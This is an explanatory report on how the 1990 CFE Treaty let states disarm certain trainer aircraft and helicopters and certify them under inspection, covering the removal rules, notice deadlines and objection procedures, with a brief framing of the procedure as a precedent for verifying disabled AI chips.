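# Certification inspections of disarmed aircraft and helicopters under the CFE Treaty, and their use as a model for AI chips

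## The CFE Treaty and the two ways out of its limits

In a certification inspection, inspectors from one country looked inside another country's trainer aircraft or helicopter to confirm that the owner had disarmed it. These inspections took place under the 1990 *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (CFE), which capped the heavy weapons its members could keep in Europe. A member with too many combat aircraft normally had to destroy the surplus or ground it for good. With certain trainers and helicopters, the owner could instead remove the weapon equipment, certify to the other members that it was gone, and keep flying the aircraft, which then no longer counted toward the cap. The other members could send inspectors to check, and the owner could not refuse them.

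People who design international agreements on AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, look at this procedure because they face a similar problem. If an agreement counts certain chips, an owner may prefer to disable some of them rather than destroy them. Other countries then need a way to confirm that the disabled chips, which still look like counted ones, can no longer do the same work.

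### Who signed, and what they limited

The sixteen members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Treaty Organization, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990. In the treaty, each signatory is a "State Party" and each alliance is a "group of States Parties". The signatories' stated aim was a stable balance of forces at lower levels and, above all, an end to either side's ability to launch a surprise attack or a large-scale offensive.

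The limits applied from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, an area that *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) puts at more than six million square kilometres. Sergey Koulik, from the Soviet Union, and Richard Kokoski, from Canada, wrote the study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) while the treaty was awaiting ratification, and it is a good guide to what worried people at the time. American and Canadian territory lay outside the area, so equipment kept in North America did not count, which later mattered a good deal for trainer aircraft.

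The treaty limited five categories of weapon, called treaty-limited equipment. Each group of states could hold up to 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. A further rule stopped any one country from dominating its group by limiting each state to 5,150 combat aircraft and 1,500 attack helicopters.

Only the eastern group exceeded the ceiling on combat aircraft. According to figures that governments exchanged in February 1991, it held 8,368, which was 1,568 over the ceiling, and the Soviet Union alone was 1,461 over its national limit. NATO was more than a thousand aircraft under its ceiling. Neither group exceeded the ceiling on attack helicopters, although France, Italy and the Netherlands each held more than the share NATO had allotted them (France by 66).

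The Soviet Union collapsed before the treaty took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Treaty and the Mission*, 29 countries began to apply it provisionally in July 1992, and the division of Czechoslovakia soon raised the number to 30. Russia withdrew in 2023, according to nonproliferation-elearning.eu's *Major instruments of European conventional arms control*.

### Four phases and four kinds of inspection

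The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* describes four phases in the treaty's timetable. During the baseline validation period, which covered the first 120 days, inspectors checked the holdings that each state had declared. A three-year reduction period followed. States could start reducing their holdings during the baseline period, so they had 40 months in all. Koulik and Kokoski give the intermediate targets as 25 per cent of the required reductions in each category by month 16 and 60 per cent by month 28. Inspectors then checked what was left during the residual level validation period, which lasted another 120 days. The residual period came last and had no end date.

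Inspections came in four kinds.

| Inspection | What inspectors went to see | Quota | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared site | A notified unit or site holding treaty-limited equipment | Yes | No |
| Challenge | An area outside the notified sites | Yes | Yes |
| Reduction | The destruction or conversion of equipment at a reduction site | No | No |
| Certification | Disarmed trainers or helicopters at a certification site | No | No |

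A quota fixed how many inspections a state had to accept in a given period. It was based on the number of the state's "objects of verification", the units and sites where it kept treaty-limited equipment. For declared sites, the quota was 20 per cent of those objects in each of the two validation periods, 10 per cent a year during the reductions and 15 per cent a year afterwards. The quota for challenge inspections was a fraction of the quota for declared sites.

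A state that declared fewer objects therefore received fewer inspections, which immediately caused problems. NATO had expected the Soviet Union to declare about 1,600 objects, but the first Soviet list had 895. Western experts thought this was partly because Moscow counted a large base as one site, while NATO would have split it into several. A revised list in February 1991 had 910. At 15 per cent a year, that is about 137 inspections, compared with the 240 NATO would have expected.

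Certification inspections did not count toward the quota, so inspectors could go to every certification they heard of. This makes sense because each successful certification permanently removed aircraft or helicopters from the count, and a state that had to ration its visits might have missed many certifications.

Reduction inspections were also free of quotas, but they let inspectors watch a crew cut up a tank. In certification inspections, inspectors had the right to examine a trainer aircraft after a crew had disarmed it, but not to watch the disarming.

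States could take disagreements about any of this to the Joint Consultative Group, a standing body of all the States Parties. It first met on 29 November 1990, ten days after the signing, and the Soviet count of objects was among the first things it discussed. It held regular sessions twice a year, behind closed doors, and any member could request an extra one, which had to open within 15 days. The Group could settle ambiguities in the treaty, resolve technical questions and take up suspected evasions. It decided by consensus, meaning that no representative objected. A state could therefore raise a doubt about another's certification, but any state could block a decision that went against it.

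### Why look-alikes were a problem

The Federation of American Scientists' *Anatomy of the CFE Treaty*, part of a history of the American inspection agency, describes how NATO and the eastern states disagreed over which aircraft to count as combat aircraft. NATO wanted to count any aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions. The eastern states wanted to classify aircraft by mission and leave out defensive interceptors and combat aircraft used as trainers, arguing that neither supported an offensive by ground forces. NATO's negotiators replied that such exclusions would create a legal hiding place. The wider dispute over combat aircraft lasted so long that in September 1990, two months before the signing, US Secretary of State James Baker said publicly that the treaty might have to leave them out. The two groups did not agree on the limit of 6,800 until 15 October.

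NATO mostly got its way on the definition. Every version of a listed combat aircraft counts, whatever its owner uses it for. The definition leaves out only "primary trainers", simple aircraft for basic flying lessons that carry at most a little armament for practice. Koulik and Kokoski thought this exclusion was harmless because a primary trainer is easy to tell from a true combat aircraft and hard to turn into one.

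Two-seat versions of front-line fighters were harder to classify. A pilot learning to fly a fast jet needs an instructor in the same aircraft, and the simplest way to make room for one is to build the fighter with a second cockpit. James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, gave the two-seat MiG-23 as an example, and Koulik and Kokoski report his view that such trainers can fight, perhaps with slightly less range because of the weight of the extra cockpit. Exempting them all would let a state keep a reserve of fighters outside the ceiling by calling them trainers, but counting them all would use up part of its allowance on aircraft that were really for teaching.

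Disarming trainers solves the problem only if other states can tell a disarmed trainer from an armed one, which they can't do from a distance. Koulik and Kokoski put the best satellite resolution of the day at 10 to 15 centimetres, enough to identify all the weapons under the treaty when they stood in the open. An analyst could recognise a MiG-23 at that resolution but couldn't see whether its cockpit still had a weapon-control panel. The numbers painted on the aircraft weren't much help either, because Warsaw Pact air forces routinely used the same number, in the same colour, on more than one aircraft. Koulik and Kokoski concluded that checking look-alike trainers required intrusive on-site inspection.

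Most of that work fell to NATO because the eastern states had most of their training bases, and so most of their trainers, west of the Urals, inside the treaty area. NATO had large numbers of look-alike trainers too, but many were in the United States and Canada, outside that area. Since only the eastern states had to cut their aircraft, Koulik and Kokoski expected NATO to concentrate on those cuts and on the disarmed trainers, while the Soviet Union would check that NATO did not build up past its ceiling.

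Koulik and Kokoski call helicopters one of the hardest problems of the negotiation, because the same airframe can be used for combat, military support or civilian work. A dedicated attack helicopter is easy to recognise because it has no room inside for passengers or cargo. General-purpose helicopters were harder to classify because they can carry troops one day and anti-tank missiles the next.

The treaty defines an attack helicopter as one that can fire guided weapons and has an integrated fire-control and aiming system for them. It is a "specialized" attack helicopter if its makers designed it mainly to fire guided weapons, and a "multi-purpose" one if they designed it for several military jobs. A military helicopter without the guided-weapon equipment is a "combat support helicopter", which does not count against the ceiling even though it may carry guns, unguided rockets and bombs. Some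 types, including the Soviet Mi-8 and the British Wessex, appear on both the multi-purpose and the combat support lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the helicopter protocol explains that the owner declared which list each of these machines belonged on according to its equipment, so one Mi-8 could count against the ceiling while another did not.

The same difficulty came up with armoured vehicles, and a small modification could exempt thousands of them from the limits. Some units used the Soviet MT-LB to carry infantry, in which case it counted, but most MT-LBs towed artillery. The negotiators agreed that an MT-LB would not count once its owner had removed the seats on the left side and welded in ammunition racks at six or more points. According to Soviet figures at signature, all but 1,300 of the country's 10,200 MT-LBs had already been modified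 this way.

### Reclassification: the exit for trainers

States could reduce their numbers in several ways. Most of the options for combat aircraft ended their flying days: the owner could cut the aircraft up, put it on display, use it to train mechanics on the ground, or turn it into a target drone. A tank could become a bulldozer or a crane, but then it had to leave the armed forces. Reclassification, which was available for trainers, was unusual because it let the aircraft keep flying in military service. The owner had to remove everything used to carry, aim or fire weapons, along with electronic warfare and reconnaissance equipment, and then certify the result. An aircraft that had never had any of this equipment needed only the certification.

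The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions*, the treaty text on the subject, opens this way out to seven Soviet-designed models: the MiG-15U, MiG-21U, MiG-23U, MiG-25U, Su-15U, Su-17U and UIL-28. States had 40 months from entry into force to use it. Each state could remove at most 550 aircraft from its count, of which at most 130 could be MiG-25Us, and every aircraft still counted as a combat aircraft until its certification was complete. Removing 550 trainers would have covered nearly 38 per cent of the Soviet Union's surplus, which was 1,461 aircraft in the 1991 figures.

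The treaty doesn't define a combat-capable trainer. According to the American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XXII*, the negotiators worked from a shared understanding that two-cockpit versions of single-cockpit aircraft were candidates for the list. They then permanently closed the list at seven trainer types. States could update the treaty's general lists of equipment as new types came into service, but they couldn't add to the trainer list, so they had nothing to gain from designing a new fighter to use this way out of the limits.

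NATO itself chose not to include Western aircraft. Its air forces mostly trained pilots on two-seat versions of modern fighters such as the F-16, which were fully capable of combat and too valuable to disarm. NATO also had no surplus aircraft. The seven eastern models were versions of older types with limited fighting value, and their owners used them more for training than for combat. Neither side therefore gave up much. The eastern states gave up some weak fighters that they wanted as trainers anyway, and NATO gave up its claim to have them destroyed in return for the right to look inside them.

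### Recategorization: the exit for helicopters

The rules for taking helicopters out of the limits were looser in some respects. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* (treaty text, Federation of American Scientists), a state could turn a multi-purpose attack helicopter into a combat support helicopter by removing its guided-weapon equipment and certifying the removal. A multi-purpose helicopter without such equipment needed only the certification. The protocol sets no cap on numbers, no closed list of models and no separate deadline, and both groups of states could use it. The helicopter could also keep its guns and unguided rockets, whereas a trainer had to be unarmed.

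Specialized attack helicopters could not leave the limits this way. All versions of a specialized type counted, whatever equipment their owner had removed, with one exception that the Soviet Union obtained. It could hold up to 100 Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters without counting them. These were versions of its main attack helicopter equipped for reconnaissance, artillery spotting or sampling for chemical, biological and radiological contamination. Any beyond 100 counted, however they were equipped. NATO disliked the exception because it thought crews could quickly convert these helicopters back for attack, but it accepted that there were not many of them.

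## What had to be removed from aircraft and helicopters

The treaty's definitions determined what an owner had to remove. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* defines a combat aircraft as one armed and equipped to attack targets with missiles, rockets, bombs, guns or other weapons, and it includes versions that do reconnaissance or electronic warfare. A trainer that lost its weapons but kept its cameras or radar jammers could therefore still have counted, so the owner had to remove all of this equipment. For helicopters, only the equipment for guided weapons mattered, and a helicopter without it was no longer an attack helicopter, even if it still had guns.

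### The trainer list

The protocol text from the Federation of American Scientists lists four groups of components that the owner had to remove from a trainer. Three of them are used to operate a weapon. The pilot chooses the weapon on a cockpit panel, arms it, lines up the target in a sight, and presses a button. This sends an electrical signal through the wing to a rack or rail, which releases the weapon.

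The protocol starts with the equipment for attaching weapons: special hardpoints, launching devices and weapon mounting areas. A hardpoint is a reinforced place under the wing or fuselage with fittings for carrying a heavy load in flight. Launching devices are the rails and racks that hold and release missiles or bombs, and a mounting area is a space such as a gun bay. Owners had to remove only the attachments specifically for weapons. Many hardpoints can also carry fuel tanks, which are useful on a trainer, so a general-purpose hardpoint could stay as long as its weapon-only fittings no longer worked.

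The units and panels of the weapon-control systems, which the crew uses to select, arm and fire or launch weapons, also had to be removed. Some of this equipment is visible in the cockpit, and a two-seater can have it in both cockpits. The rest consists of electronic boxes elsewhere in the aircraft, which are harder to find and recognise.

The third group is aiming equipment and weapon guidance systems. A sight shows the pilot where a shell or bomb will go, and guidance equipment gives a missile its target or steers it after launch. The negotiators made an exception for units "integral to navigation and flight control systems". The gyroscopes that supply a bombsight with the aircraft's orientation may also supply the pilot's instruments, and an aircraft without them isn't safe to fly. But the exception is also the weakest point in the list, because the protocol contains no test for what counts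 as integral. The aircraft's owner made the first judgement, and other states could dispute it only if they knew the aircraft well enough.

The last group is electronic warfare equipment, which detects, jams or deceives an enemy's radars and radios, and reconnaissance equipment, such as cameras and other sensors. None of it is used to fire weapons, but a state that kept it could have turned surplus trainers into jamming or reconnaissance aircraft, which count as combat aircraft, and left them out of its total. The state also had to remove the antennae, which inspectors could look for on the outside of the aircraft.

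The standard for a reclassified trainer was therefore stricter than the one for a primary trainer. Primary trainers such as the British Hawk and the Czechoslovak L-39 could keep their light practice armament, but a reclassified MiG-21U couldn't keep even a rack for practice bombs. The difference makes sense because the MiG-21U was a version of a fighter, and a practice rack could have given its owner a start on re-arming it.

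### The helicopter list

The helicopter protocol, also from the Federation of American Scientists, required the owner to remove only two kinds of equipment: attachments specifically for guided weapons, such as special hardpoints and launching devices, and all integrated fire-control and aiming systems for those weapons, including the wiring.

Removing the electronics used to guide anti-tank missiles mattered at least as much as removing the launch rails. With a typical missile of the period, the gunner kept a stabilised sight on the target while equipment on the helicopter sent steering commands to the missile in flight. Without the sight and this equipment, a crew could perhaps have launched the missile but could not have guided it to a tank.

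The American commentary on this protocol, from the Federation of American Scientists, says the weapons a converted helicopter could keep were for self-defence or "area suppression", which means firing over an area to keep enemy troops down. Koulik and Kokoski note that any transport helicopter can carry weapons, but that it would fight very differently from an attack helicopter. That is a fair military argument for drawing the line at guided weapons, because they let a helicopter destroy tanks from a distance. *The CFE Treaty* (1991), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee report that recommended US ratification, also gives a more practical motive, saying that the negotiators defined the helicopter category so that every country could convert enough attack helicopters to avoid having to destroy any.

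| | Reclassified trainer | Recategorized helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| What it could no longer do | Use any weapon, or operate electronic warfare or reconnaissance systems | Use guided weapons |
| Weapon attachments | Remove all those specifically for weapons | Remove those specifically for guided weapons |
| Weapon-control units and panels | Remove | Remove those for guided weapons |
| Aiming and guidance equipment | Remove unless integral to navigation and flight control | Remove integrated systems for guided weapons |
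| Electronic warfare and reconnaissance equipment | Remove, with antennae | May keep |
| Wiring | Remove, or cut out accessible sections if removal is impracticable | Remove the wiring of the guided-weapon systems |
| Weapons it could keep | None | Guns, cannons, unguided rockets, bombs and cluster bombs |
| Stamped serial number | No requirement in the trainer protocol | Required in a main part of the airframe |

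Under the requirement in the last row, every helicopter going through recategorization had to have its original manufacturer's serial number permanently stamped into a main structural member of the airframe. According to the American commentary, this was meant to help inspectors, who needed to know which machine they were looking at because one Mi-8 could count while an almost identical one did not. Changing a stamped number is more likely to leave marks than repainting one on the tail, which a crew can do in an afternoon.

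### Fixed hardpoints and buried wiring

Some of the equipment was part of the structure, so the negotiators could not order owners to remove everything. Cutting out a hardpoint built into the wing, for example, could weaken the wing enough to ground the aircraft. Owners instead had to make these integral hardpoints unusable with the forbidden equipment, which meant all weapons and the electronic systems on a trainer, and only guided weapons on a helicopter. They had to do the same to the special elements of general-purpose hardpoints that worked only with such equipment.

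Neither protocol specifies how to disable a hardpoint. An owner could presumably have cut off a lug, filled a bolt hole or welded a fitting shut, as long as the hardpoint could no longer be used for the forbidden purpose. This flexibility suited aircraft of different designs, but it allowed disputes over whether a particular weld or filled hole was good enough.

Weapon wiring runs through the wings and fuselage, often bundled with the wires for lights, fuel pumps and instruments, so removing all of it could mean taking much of the aircraft apart. The trainer protocol therefore required the owner to remove the wiring but, where that was not technically practicable, let the owner cut out sections "in accessible areas" instead.

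Cutting wiring in accessible places let inspectors see the gap. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, they could look in the cockpit and behind the access panels that covered the places where components and wiring had been. A cut deep inside a sealed wing would have been much harder to confirm. But mechanics could also reach the accessible places to put the wire back. The protocol doesn't set a minimum length for the missing section or a minimum number of cuts, so an owner could leave most of a circuit in place.

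The rules for destroying tanks are much more exact than those for disarming aircraft. A crew cutting up a tank had to sever the gun tube within 100 millimetres of the breech ring, among other cuts. If the crew crushed the tank instead, it had to reduce the width of the hull and turret by at least 20 per cent. Inspectors could check both measurements with a tape measure, but for a disarmed trainer they had to judge whether the remaining equipment could still work.

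The helicopter rule was stricter on one point, because it did not let the owner cut the wiring instead of removing it. This was probably because removal was a smaller job on helicopters. Guided-weapon equipment was often added to a helicopter designed for several roles, and its wiring was only part of the weapon wiring on board. The owner could leave the circuits for guns and unguided rockets in place.

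### Aircraft with nothing to remove

Trainers and helicopters with none of the forbidden components went through what the protocols call "certification alone". The American commentary on the trainer protocol, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes these trainers as never having been armed. The protocol itself is broader, because it requires only that the aircraft have none of the components. Under that wording, a state that had stripped a trainer years before the treaty could also have used certification alone.

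Disarmed aircraft and aircraft that had never been armed both counted toward the limit of 550 trainers per state, and other states had the same right to inspect both. Giving inspectors fewer rights over the never-armed aircraft would have made little sense, because an empty space in a cockpit looks much the same whether the factory left it empty or a mechanic recently emptied it. The owner's account of the aircraft's past was also one of the things in doubt.

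A state could use certification alone, without any work on the helicopter, to remove a multi-purpose attack helicopter from its total if the helicopter had no guided-weapon capability. Multi-purpose attack helicopters are by definition equipped to use guided weapons, but according to the American commentary, a state could choose to declare a helicopter in this category even if it lacked that capability. A state might do this to keep a whole fleet in one category, for instance, and later want the unequipped helicopters out of its total.

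### The technical package

Before a state disarmed its first trainer of a given model, it had to send every other State Party a technical description of the job. The deadline was at least 42 days ahead. The package had to contain:

- a block diagram of the major weapon, electronic warfare and reconnaissance components, with what each one did and how they connected
- a general description of the disarming process and a list of the components to be removed
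- a photograph of each of those components in place, and another of the same spot after its removal

One package covered all aircraft of the same model, so a state using the procedure for all seven trainer models would have sent seven packages. The helicopter package was similar but covered only guided-weapon equipment, and a state needed only one for each type of helicopter.

Somewhat oddly, the photographs of the empty spots were also due 42 days before the state disarmed its first aircraft. Taken literally, this required the state to have already removed each component from some aircraft, at least temporarily, or to have a similar aircraft without it. In practice, a state would probably have prepared one aircraft as a sample, photographed the work, and sent out the pictures before finishing the disarming. This would have helped it find out which components its mechanics could remove before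 it committed to a list.

According to the American commentary, the package was meant to let other states judge in advance whether the planned disarming was adequate, and to make the later inspection easier. Neither protocol gave those states a right to approve or veto the plan during the 42 days. A state that spotted a missing component could complain, but the owner could legally go ahead. The owner would still have been wise to listen, since other states could hold up the certification later.

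The second purpose was probably more important. An American or Dutch inspector climbing into a MiG-23U would have found dozens of unfamiliar switches and boxes. A box might be part of the radio or the bomb-release system, and a gap in the panel might be where a crew had removed something or where there had never been anything. With the photographs, the inspector could compare a spot in the cockpit with the same spot before and after the work. The diagram helped with what the photographs couldn't show, such as a hidden unit that still connected a trigger to a wing.

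When a state first certified a trainer that needed no disarming, it had to send the diagram, list and photographs for an armed version of the same type, because an inspector can't confirm that something is absent without knowing what it looks like and where it would be. A state that declared both multi-purpose attack and combat support helicopters of the same type had to supply the same information when the treaty entered into force, even if it had no conversions planned. It was already flying both versions, and other states needed a way to tell them apart.

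States also exchanged photographs to distinguish armoured vehicles that looked alike. These photographs had to show the interior of the exempt vehicle, including the feature that made it different. The treaty required them to be black and white, 13 by 18 centimetres and in sharp focus, and to include a measuring stick marked in half-metres. The two disarming protocols have no comparable standards, so the usefulness of a photograph of a weapon panel depended a good deal on the state that took it.

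The package's most serious weakness was that the owner wrote it. A dishonest owner could leave a component off the diagram and in the aircraft, and inspectors who relied on the list would have no reason to look for it. NATO had some protection against this because Germany took over East German weapons when it reunified in October 1990. The treaty's list of NATO combat aircraft therefore includes the MiG-21 and MiG-23, and the American commentary says Germany may also have acquired some of the listed trainers. NATO experts could have opened up an armed aircraft of the same family and compared it with what Moscow had sent them. For a type that no other state had, inspectors would have had to rely much more on the owner's honesty.

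### How easily an owner could reverse the work

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee wrote that states had to eliminate or modify their surplus weapons so that they would be "unusable as offensive weapon systems". A certified trainer met this standard when it was inspected, but it could stop meeting it if the state reinstalled the removed equipment, and the protocols did little to make that difficult.

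Neither protocol required the owner to destroy the removed parts, hand them over or report where they went. The owner could use whatever technical means it thought necessary to disarm the aircraft or helicopter. A crew could saw out a control panel, or unscrew it, label the connectors and store everything, and either method met the standard as long as the panel was gone.

The treaty's rules for destruction and most other reductions go further. Its separate protocol on reduction normally required states to reduce weapons in a way that would "preclude their further use or restoration for military purposes". That standard couldn't sensibly apply to disarmed trainers, because the air force was meant to keep using them to train military pilots, which is a military purpose. The negotiators could have written a narrower rule against restoring the weapons, such as one requiring owners to destroy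 the removed panels, but they didn't.

Destroying the parts might not have achieved much. The treaty let each group keep thousands of combat aircraft, including armed versions of the listed trainers, and those aircraft needed spare sights, racks and control panels. A state that wanted to re-arm its trainers could have taken compatible parts from its ordinary stores or from a retired fighter. To prevent this, other states would have had to control the whole supply of parts by inspecting depots and factories as well as aircraft.

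The American commentary on the trainer protocol gives no estimate of how long re-arming would take. The closest official judgement is NATO's worry that the exempt Mi-24R and Mi-24K could be converted quickly, but those helicopters had not gone through a disarming procedure, so the comparison is loose.

Koulik and Kokoski discuss similar problems with tanks. They cite the analyst Ivan Oelrich, who concluded that inspections could not verify limits on laser rangefinders, even if inspectors could look inside the tank, because a crew could add the device fairly quickly afterwards. They also report an estimate that soldiers could bring a tank out of storage in about three hours, or six if its turret was 200 kilometres away. So separating a weapon from one of its main parts delayed its return to use very little if the owner kept both and had designed them to fit back together.

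Re-arming a trainer would almost certainly have taken longer than reattaching a turret. The owner would have had to restore the racks, the panels, the sight and the circuits between them, repair any hardpoints it had made unusable, and then test whether weapons released safely in flight. Removing several kinds of equipment at once was an obstacle because a pilot could not have aimed or released a bomb if only the rack had been put back. Still, a well-equipped air force workshop could have done the work without an aircraft factory. The wiring would probably have been the hardest part to restore if the owner had removed all of it. The job would have been easiest on a trainer where the crew had only cut short sections of wiring behind access panels.

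Helicopters were easier to convert back. A recategorized helicopter could keep its guns and rockets, along with their controls and ordinary hardpoints, so the owner only had to restore the guided-weapon equipment. The owner might also have had other helicopters of the same type that still legally carried that equipment, and crews and mechanics who worked with it every day. Removing all the wiring slowed this down somewhat, but it probably would not have stopped a determined state.

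Limits on which trainers could use the procedure and how many reduced the damage that re-arming could do. Even a state that secretly re-armed all 550 trainers it was allowed to remove from the count would have gained old two-seat aircraft equal to about 8 per cent of its group's ceiling of 6,800. Helicopters had no such cap. For both trainers and helicopters, states relied on later inspections of the interiors to catch an owner that put the equipment back.

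## Notices, deadlines and the objection period

A trainer still counted as a combat aircraft after mechanics removed its weapon equipment. To take it out of the count, the owner had to announce a certification, carry it out, report the result to every other State Party, and wait 30 days for objections. Most of the deadlines come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, the treaty text on all four kinds of inspection, and they were the same for trainers and helicopters.

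Suppose an eastern air force wants to keep 12 MiG-21U trainers. It sent out the technical package for this model at least 42 days before disarming the first one, and it now plans to certify all 12 at one airfield from 16 to 18 March.

The trainer protocol (text from the Federation of American Scientists) required each state to declare, by the time the treaty entered into force, how many trainers of each model it intended to disarm and certify, and how many it intended to certify without disarming them. Other states would therefore have had a rough idea of its plans in advance, and could keep a running tally against those figures and the limit of 550.

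### The advance notice

The owner had to notify all other States Parties at least 15 days before the certification, so 1 March is the last possible day for this batch. The notice contained eight items:

- the certification site, with its geographic coordinates
- the scheduled dates
- the estimated number of aircraft, and their model
- the manufacturer's serial number of each aircraft
- the unit or location the aircraft came from
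- the unit or location they would go to afterwards
- the point of entry that inspectors had to use
- the date and time by which inspectors had to arrive there

Other states needed the coordinates because they couldn't look the site up in earlier declarations. States had to declare their reduction sites in regular exchanges of information. According to the American commentary on the trainer protocol from the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators used the separate term "certification site" so that owners would not have to declare these places as reduction sites. States could use any suitable airfield in the treaty area, and those in the same group could share one.

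The dates, the number of aircraft and their model helped an inspecting state decide whether to go and what to bring. Photographs of a MiG-23U's cockpit, for instance, would have been little help for inspecting a MiG-21U. The number was only an estimate, presumably because an aircraft might not be ready.

The serial numbers were probably the most useful item. Inspectors could use them to confirm that a trainer was one the owner had announced, and every state could later confirm that the same trainer had left the count. Without serial numbers, an owner could have disarmed a dozen trainers, shown them to inspectors in March, repainted their tail numbers and shown them again in June. It would then have removed 24 aircraft from the count with 12 of them still armed. The list also stayed useful for years, because inspectors who came across a MiG-21U at another base could check whether it had been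 certified.

Inspectors could also use an aircraft's previous unit to check the state's declarations. States told each other every year how many aircraft each unit held. If a regiment had declared 20 MiG-21Us and sent 12 of them for certification, it should have had eight left, and visiting inspectors could count them. Finding 20 would have suggested that the state had aircraft it had never declared.

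Knowing the future unit helped other states find the trainers after certification and roughly gauge the risk of re-arming. A flying school had little use for bomb racks, while a regiment that flew armed MiG-21s would have had spare racks and panels, and mechanics who knew how to fit them. Fighter regiments also needed two-seaters for ordinary training, so assignment to one did not by itself prove a plan to re-arm, but it might have affected where inspectors went first.

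The last two items were the place where inspectors had to arrive and the deadline for arriving. The owner set both so that it could start on schedule without waiting for a team that might never come.

### Arranging a visit

A state that wanted to inspect had to notify the owner at least 96 hours before its team reached the point of entry. For example, if the owner of the 12 trainers set an arrival deadline of 6 p.m. on 15 March and a team planned to land at noon that day, its government had to send the notice by noon on 11 March. The government therefore had ten days from the owner's announcement to decide whether to inspect.

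The notice gave the time and means of arrival, the languages for the visit and the report, and the names and passport numbers of the inspectors and transport crew. It also had to refer to the owner's notice, so that nobody could confuse one certification with another. If the owner had stationed the aircraft in another country, the inspecting state had to notify both governments at the same time.

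The owner had three hours to acknowledge the notice and had to send copies to all other States Parties immediately. According to the American commentary on the inspection protocol from the Federation of American Scientists, the copies were meant to warn states that used buildings on the owner's territory. A useful side effect was that all the other States Parties knew an inspection was planned.

For an inspection of a declared site, the inspecting state gave only 36 hours' notice, and its team named the site after landing. According to a Federation of American Scientists history of the American inspection agency, such an inspection could begin 44 hours after the notice, which left very little time to move or hide large amounts of equipment. Surprise was much less useful at a certification because the owner had chosen the aircraft, the place and the dates, and had every reason to have the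 aircraft ready.

If the owner couldn't admit the team at noon, it could move the arrival up to two hours earlier or later, provided it said so within 24 hours of the original notice. A team running more than two hours late had to give a new arrival time, no more than six hours after the original one. If it couldn't do that, its notice lapsed and the inspection did not go ahead.

A state could lose its only chance to see the batch if bad weather delayed its team until the notice lapsed. If the team gave up at 6 p.m. on 15 March, the state would presumably have had to send a new notice and wait another 96 hours. The team would then have landed on the evening of 19 March, a day after the certification ended. The best protection was to send a joint team, since a team could include inspectors from several states, and the owner did not have to accept more than one team at a time at each site anyway.

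Inspectors could stay at the site for up to two days. They had to tell their escorts at least 24 hours before they intended to leave, possibly before they had looked inside half the aircraft. A team going on to another certification site or a reduction site had to announce that at the same time, and could go only if its government had already sent a 96-hour notice for the second visit.

Before leaving, the team gave the escorts a written report. The escorts had an hour to add comments and countersign it, unless the two sides agreed on longer. If a factual doubt, which the treaty calls an "ambiguity", remained at the end of the visit, the report had to include the question, the escorts' explanations and any relevant photographs.

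### How the batch left the count

The owner had to notify all other States Parties within seven days of completing the certification. For the 12 trainers, that meant by 25 March. The completion notice repeated much of the advance notice, but replaced the estimated number of aircraft with the final number and the scheduled dates with the actual ones. It also listed the serial numbers, the site and the units the trainers were going to.

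Other states could compare the two notices to find discrepancies. If the completion notice listed only 11 of the 12 serial numbers from the advance notice, the omitted aircraft was still a combat aircraft, and the other states knew which one it was. If it listed a serial number that was not in the advance notice, the owner had certified an aircraft without giving inspectors 15 days' warning, and other states would have had good grounds to object.

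A state had 30 days from receiving the completion notice to notify all the others that it saw an ambiguity in the certification. If none did, the certification was final, whether or not anyone had inspected it.

| Date | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The owner announces the certification | At least 15 days before |
| Noon, 11 March | Another state announces that its team will land at noon on 15 March | At least 96 hours before |
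| 3 p.m., 11 March | The owner has acknowledged the notice | Within three hours |
| 16–18 March | The owner certifies the 12 trainers | Inspectors give 24 hours' notice before leaving |
| 25 March | The owner reports completion | Within seven days |
| 24 April | The objection period ends and the 12 trainers leave the count | 30 days after receipt |

The whole sequence takes 54 days. The owner could have shortened it by a week by reporting completion on 18 March, and the trainers would then have left the count on 17 April. The seven-day deadline needed no penalty, because an owner that reported late only delayed the start of the 30 days and kept its own aircraft in the count for longer.

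The dates in the table depend on some readings of the text that could be disputed. The trainer protocol counts the 30 days from receipt of the notice, while the American commentary on the inspection protocol counts them from when the owner provided it. Neither covers the case where the notice reaches one capital two days after the others. The table also assumes that a "day" is a calendar day. At their 1996 review conference, the parties agreed that the five-day deadline for reporting large changes in holdings meant five working days, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Addendum to Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Related Documents* (1996) records. They did not agree at that conference to read the certification deadlines the same way.

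It is also somewhat unclear exactly when the trainers stopped counting toward the owner's total. Under the trainer protocol, the process is complete when the owner has finished the certification procedures, provided that nobody objects in the following 30 days. This could mean that the trainers left the count in March, subject to cancellation if anyone objected. The American commentary on the inspection protocol more simply treats the process as complete when the 30 days are over. It would have been wise for an owner to wait until then, because an aircraft that it dropped from its total too early might have had to be added back.

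Trainers also had to complete this process within 40 months. The treaty entered into force on 9 November 1992, but the parties agreed to count their deadlines from 17 July 1992, when they had begun applying it provisionally. The 40 months therefore ended in mid-November 1995. The protocol doesn't specify whether the 30 days for objections had to fit within that period. To be safe, an owner would have needed to send its last completion notices by mid-October.

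### The same batch with an objection

Now suppose a team does visit the airfield on 16 March and, behind the rear seat of one trainer, finds a metal box that doesn't appear in the technical package. The escorts say it is part of the navigation system, which the owner may keep. The inspectors aren't convinced and include the question and a photograph of the box in their report. The owner sends its completion notice on 25 March as planned. On 20 April, the inspectors' government notifies all other States Parties that it considers the certification ambiguous.

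On 24 April, the MiG-21Us stay in the count. Under the protocol, "such reclassification" is not complete until the matter is resolved, but the text doesn't specify whether this applies to the whole batch or only to the aircraft with the box. It would be sensible to release the other 11 from the count and argue only about that one. A stubborn objector could reply that the same mechanics had disarmed all 12, so the same doubt applied to them all. An owner worried about this could have certified its trainers in smaller batches, but that would have required more notices and more visits.

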